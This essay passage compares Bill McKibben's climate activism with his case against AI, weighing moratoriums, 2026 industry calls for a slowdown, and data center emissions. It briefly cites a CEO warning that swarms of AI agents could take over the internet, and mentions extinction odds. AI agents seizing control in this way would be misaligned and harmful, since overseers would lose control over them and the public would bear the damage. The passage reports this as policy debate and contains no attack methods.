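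McKibben, Hopkins and Bregman disagree about the remedy. Hopkins calls climate change a failure of will, since people know how to stop it, and AI a failure of knowledge, since Hubinger has said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. McKibben thinks no knowledge is missing, because people can decline to build it. Bregman replies that this doesn't work, because if California stops the data centers, companies will build them in Texas, and if Texas stops them, in Abu Dhabi. He wants expert government institutes, international treaties and more AI built in democracies. Hopkins is more hopeful about restraint, since it would take agreement among only a few thousand people at about five companies, though Bregman's objection applies to that too. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models and compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes,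 although Kennedy places him firmly among those who would slow AI down.

McKibben wants to stop AI development even though he ranks AI second to climate change, while Bregman rejects a moratorium even though he thinks denial about AI could be more disastrous than denial about the climate. Their rankings explain little of this disagreement. Bregman expects AI to be very useful and to arrive whatever the democracies do, and McKibben doesn't believe either claim.

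### Does the ranking fit the odds he quotes?

Taken at face value, a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Climate change would have to kill many more people than that to be "by far" the bigger threat on the same measure, and McKibben gives no such estimate. He told the Los Angeles Times that the lowest forecasts were for 200 million climate refugees this century, but most refugees survive. Counting future people adds more to the expected toll from AI than to the toll from climate change, unless climate change could also end the species.

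He may not believe the 10 percent figure. At 1 percent, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, which climate change might plausibly exceed. He also repeats Bill Gates's remark that it would be "pretty hard" for AI to kill every last person, and Gates's best guess of a billion deaths. A 10 percent chance of a billion deaths gives an expected toll of 100 million.

Or he may not be counting expected deaths. The world he says he loves includes its other "creatures", and warming is already destroying many of them, whereas nobody knows what a hostile AI would do to coral reefs. He also tends to call climate change the biggest thing human beings have ever done, which describes how much they have already changed. He can keep his ranking on either reading, but it then has little bearing on which danger is more likely to kill people in the next ten years. The odds he quotes support Hinton's answer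 to that question.

McKibben can consider AI the second-largest threat and still demand an end to it, especially since he thinks ending it would sacrifice very little. His demand does depend on what he means by "realistically", and he has never said how likely the deaths of billions must be before a technology becomes unconscionable.

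## What does he think AI politics should learn from the climate fight?

McKibben's advice to people who want to stop AI comes mostly from watching the climate movement organize too late. He told Scientific American that when he wrote *The End of Nature*, at 27, his theory of change was simply that people would read his book and then change. By 2019 he thought books and arguments were only part of the work, and he was spending most of his time building movements.

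### Lessons from a slow fight

McKibben thought the engineers had done their job. The price of a solar panel had fallen 90 percent in a decade, but the switch to clean energy was still too slow because the fossil fuel industry had enough political power to delay it. His main example was Exxon. He told The Intercept that major oil companies knew in the 1980s what carbon emissions would do and spent millions on lobbying and disinformation instead of changing course. Internal documents that journalists published in 2015 support him about Exxon. The company's scientists were modeling the greenhouse effect by the early 1980s, and its executives later spent years telling the public that the science was uncertain.

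McKibben concluded that people should start resisting gene editing and similar technologies early, because control gets much harder "once there is a huge, powerful industry behind something". In 2019 he still thought there was time. In his early 2026 essay *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, he quotes an estimate that companies will spend $6.7 trillion by 2030 on data centers and what they need to run. The advice to start early may still help with germline engineering, but it is too late for AI, whose opponents now face the kind of industry he warned about.

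He also noticed in 2019 that the new technologies made some people on both the political left and right uneasy, and he wondered whether they could work together. The climate movement mainly shows the danger of relying on one party. Ted Nordhaus argued in The New Atlantis that the movement had seriously harmed itself by allying wholly with Joe Biden and the Democrats, because Republicans then set about dismantling Biden's climate policies. Nordhaus meant this as a criticism of McKibben, but it is also a good argument for the cooperation between left and right that McKibben suggested.

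### Have people held back before?

McKibben bases his hope on his claim in *Enough* that people, unlike beavers, can decide not to build. In his 2023 essay on AI, he gave three very different examples, writing that societies had so far "reined in nuclear and biological weapons, designer babies", and a few other very dangerous inventions.

Nuclear weapons are a mixed case. The United States and the Soviet Union made tens of thousands, and about 12,000 warheads still exist. But some countries that could have built them, such as Sweden and Switzerland, decided not to, and South Africa dismantled the few it had. Only nine countries have them now, far fewer than many experts expected in the 1960s, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Some countries have practiced relinquishment, but the world still lives with the technology under partial control, which is roughly what AI companies say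 they want for AI.

Governments did agree in 1972 to stop developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons program. Designer babies come closest to what McKibben wants for AI, because many countries banned them before anyone could make one. The biophysicist He Jiankui broke the taboo in 2018 by creating gene-edited twins in China, and a court there sent him to prison for three years. His experiment didn't end the general restraint, but it showed that a few people can violate it.

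None of these inventions had many paying customers when governments restricted them. Generals could give up germ weapons fairly easily because the weapons were unpredictable and might infect their own side. AI has a vast number of users and investors, so a ban would take away something people already have. AI may be easier to police than germ weapons in one respect, because a secret weapons program can fit inside an ordinary laboratory, while the most powerful AI systems need data centers that use as much power as a city.

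### When the industry asked to slow down

In September 2026 AI companies called for a slowdown in their own industry, which McKibben's experience with Exxon had not prepared him for. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). A few days later, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

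McKibben responded three days after Amodei's call with *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*. He thought the slowdown calls might create an opening for "common sense across the entire apocalypse front". He credited the residents who had spent a year fighting data centers and "the courage of a few kids in the AI industry", and noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a moratorium many months earlier. The timing supports him about Coxon. Protests over water and noise are harder to connect with what a handful of executives said one Saturday, though the protests had made AI a subject that politicians could not ignore.

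Oil companies have endorsed climate policies, which qualifies McKibben's remark that nothing like this had happened in forty years of the climate fight. Exxon said for years that it favored a carbon tax. In 2021, Greenpeace secretly filmed an Exxon lobbyist saying that such a tax would never pass and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. McKibben doesn't mention this episode, but it is a more useful precedent for September than Exxon's denials, because a company loses little by supporting a rule that nobody is about to pass.

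In November, Amodei followed with a more specific plan that includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He also suggested letting the government block the training or release of a model. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves, often by making them too expensive for rivals to follow.

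Sacks had already told the labs to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. He thinks product liability, the threat of lawsuits from people harmed by a product, should discipline AI companies, and that they shouldn't need official approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also told reporters that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). His proposal might work for ordinary harms, but it doesn't address the danger of extinction that Coxon described, because nobody would be left to sue.

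The suspicion of capture extends beyond the White House. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article in the liberal New Republic, called Trump a fool for saying AI needed no regulation but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported in the conservative National Review that the November plan had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

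McKibben's lesson about Exxon gives some support to this suspicion, but Exxon played down a danger to avoid regulation, whereas Amodei publicizes one and asks for regulation. His rules would apply to the companies building the most advanced models, including his own, and a compulsory wait would set back the leading company most. Audits could still discourage newcomers. A reasonable test is whether the labs still support the rules when Congress is close to passing a version the labs didn't write.

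McKibben also wants to reopen the question of whether to build AI, which Amodei is not offering to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so the question was never only whether to build it. A 90-day wait would do nothing for the cartoonists, and it might make people more willing to accept the model that came after it.

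### A speech for Democrats

McKibben was building on Sargent (2026), who argued in *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI* that most Democrats had more or less the right position on AI but defended it too narrowly to convey the stakes. McKibben agreed that they were playing "small ball" and thought one of them could make a career by linking the fear of AI to the growing unease about an overheating world.

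His draft speech opens by blaming tariffs, "stupid wars" and corruption for the price of groceries, gas and rent. He then writes that some moments call for larger questions. He adds that nobody asked for AI, almost nobody wants a data center in the neighborhood, and nobody volunteered to give up a job to a bot.

Starting the speech with bills is shrewd, but the speech conflicts with his hope for a coalition of left and right. He writes that responsible leaders means, "I tremble to say, Democrats", and a Republican who fears AI would have trouble applauding a speech that begins by attacking a Republican president's record. AI's opponents could also lose some support by joining the two causes. Breakthrough Journal's *The Climate Hushing Is Coming from Inside the House* reports that Democrats in Congress have mentioned climate change less in press releases since 2022. McKibben blames consultants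 who read polls. The article argues that the cause is material and has little to do with messaging. If that's right, a better speech won't reverse the decline.

### How data centers joined the two causes

The connection between AI and climate change was mostly philosophical in *Falter*, but data centers have made it practical. In 2019 McKibben described how the climate movement moved from divestment and pipelines to the banks that finance oil companies. A pipeline gives protesters a physical target they can stop, because it needs permits and people live near it. Data centers give AI's opponents a similar target.

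By December 2025, towns or counties in at least fourteen states had imposed moratoriums on building data centers, according to a writer McKibben quotes in his early 2026 essay, and more than 200 groups had called for a national moratorium. McKibben admitted that he had found the debate hard to grasp, but concluded that the call for a moratorium was sound. His group Third Act joined the campaign in New York State. Its organizing director, Michael Richardson, feared that the fossil fuel industry would use new data centers as an excuse to put climate policy on hold, and wanted the state to pause their construction instead.

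Climate activists had their own reasons to join these local fights. In *Climate activists take on a new foe*, Yoder (2026) found that the fights were giving the movement new energy while national climate action stalled. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the writer Naomi Klein called the fight against unchecked AI development the "most unifying struggle" of her life and described AI's demand for power as a lifeline for fossil fuels.

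Gas companies' behavior supports Klein. When Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, a longtime backer of AI, proposed some limits on data centers in September, the state's shale gas trade group said it was disappointed. *The Two Horsemen* quotes the reaction as proof that "the oil boys" know what AI is worth to them. The reaction is better evidence for a single cause than the ideology McKibben once attributed to both industries, because it shows the gas industry openly depending on AI for customers.

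The alliance also crosses party lines, at least for now. Cohen (2026) argued in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* that opposition to data centers could unite red and blue areas, and rural and urban ones. McKibben's favorite example is Mervin Raudabaugh, an 86-year-old Pennsylvania farmer who turned down $15 million from a developer and sold his land to a conservancy for $2 million. But Teirstein and Yoder (2026) reported in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that some experts doubted data centers could stay out of party politics for long.

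A coalition like this might also break up once some of its members get what they want. Many of them object to noise, water use or the price of electricity, and a rich company can fix all of those. McKibben himself has named terms on which he might accept data centers. If society decides that it wants them, he wrote, developers should follow a rule he calls BEYONCE, for "Bring Your Own New Clean Energy". By October he wanted to shut AI down altogether. A neighbor who only wanted a quieter building has no reason to support that.

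### How much do data centers warm the planet?

Some of McKibben's allies on climate thought AI was getting too much attention. In *Hold my (warm) beer*, McKibben (2026) quotes Aniket Shah, who heads sustainability strategy at the bank Jefferies, as saying that the task is to bring 50 billion tons of greenhouse gases to zero, and that data center growth is "not in the top five" causes. Al Gore said that uncovered landfills emit far more than all AI data centers combined, and his investment firm found that air conditioning was raising energy demand more in most countries.

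McKibben's most striking figure on the other side is the forecast of an extra 15 billion cubic feet of gas a day by 2035, which comes from the research group BloombergNEF. The group had forecast less than half as much the previous December. Burning a thousand cubic feet of gas releases about 55 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the new forecast amounts to

15 million × 55 kg × 365 days ≈ 300 million tons a year

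or about 0.6 percent of Shah's 50 billion tons, before counting leaks of unburned gas. McKibben says data centers are about to become "a giant new fossil-fuel burning country". That is fair, but the comparison flatters his case, because it ranks countries by gas alone and most of them burn coal and oil as well. The forecast is also uncertain. It allows for projects that developers never finish, but McKibben had noted in his earlier essay that requests to connect data centers to the grid might outnumber the ones that get built by five or ten to one.

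He conceded Gore's point ("fair enough") and answered partly with local examples. Oregon's 111 data centers accounted for about 23 percent of the state's retail electricity sales in 2025 and directly employed 2,630 people, according to a report by the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia. McKibben describes this as a quarter of the state's power going to "the hallucination machine", but data centers also store files and run websites, so AI's share must be smaller. The global percentage hardly matters to people in the mainly Black Tennessee neighborhoods near where Elon Musk's company xAI installed 59 gas turbines for a data center project without federal clean air permits. Those neighborhoods already had high rates of lung disease.

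His other answer is about how AI helps oil companies. Two former Microsoft employees calculated that using AI to find and produce oil and gas could cause 3.3 to 13.3 times as much climate pollution as powering AI's data centers. The low estimate is about equal to Mexico's yearly emissions and the high one to Russia's, or very roughly 1 to 4 percent of Shah's total. This harm is less certain than the harm from the electricity, because other wells might have supplied some of the same oil. A moratorium on new data centers also might not take these tools away from companies that already have them.

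So Shah and Gore are right about the world today, and McKibben is right that AI's contribution is growing and that some places are already heavily affected. His essay mainly responds to a different worry, that fear of AI will distract people from climate change. He doubted it would, because talk about data centers leads to talk about air pollution, which solar panels don't cause, and because a record El Niño was building in the Pacific.

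### Where the climate fight is a poor guide

The AI industry can argue, as oil companies never could, that its product might help solve climate change. McKibben replied in 2023 that clean power was cheap without AI. In a March 2024 essay for Common Dreams, he added that nobody could build renewable energy fast enough to power AI on top of electric cars and home heating, so "in a rational world" people would put off expanding AI until the emergency eased. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change* also objects that choosing between cost, reliability, fairness and lower emissions depends on human values, which no system can simply optimize.

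These replies are strong for electricity, where the main obstacles are political. They are weaker for steel, cement and long flights, which still lack cheap clean substitutes, so a research breakthrough would help. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls today's systems productivity tools that don't produce breakthroughs, but the mathematicians McKibben quoted in October were protesting because AI had begun to solve their research problems. McKibben could still argue that specialized systems would be enough for work on materials, as they were for proteins.

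Campaigners' methods may also work against them. Nordhaus points out that Republicans are now blocking renewable energy with local opposition, targeted taxes and permit rules, which environmentalists long used against fossil fuels. A county that has kept out a data center could use the same methods to keep out a solar farm. Hopkins calls climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge, and he thinks only a failure of will responds to pressure. He seems partly wrong, because in September pressure did at least change what AI executives were saying, but protest can't show companies how to control systems that their own scientists don't understand.

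Solar power is the part of the climate fight that AI campaigners would find hardest to copy. In 2019 McKibben said the climate needed a "one-two punch" of great engineering and great movement building, and climate campaigners can now promise people the same lights and hot showers from a cheaper source. His substitute for AI is human beings, who usually cost more than software for tasks it can do, so falling prices hurt his case against the AI companies even though they help his case against the oil companies. Klein leaves room for smaller, more specialized AI, and a movement that proposed such systems in place of the giant ones would at least have an alternative to offer.
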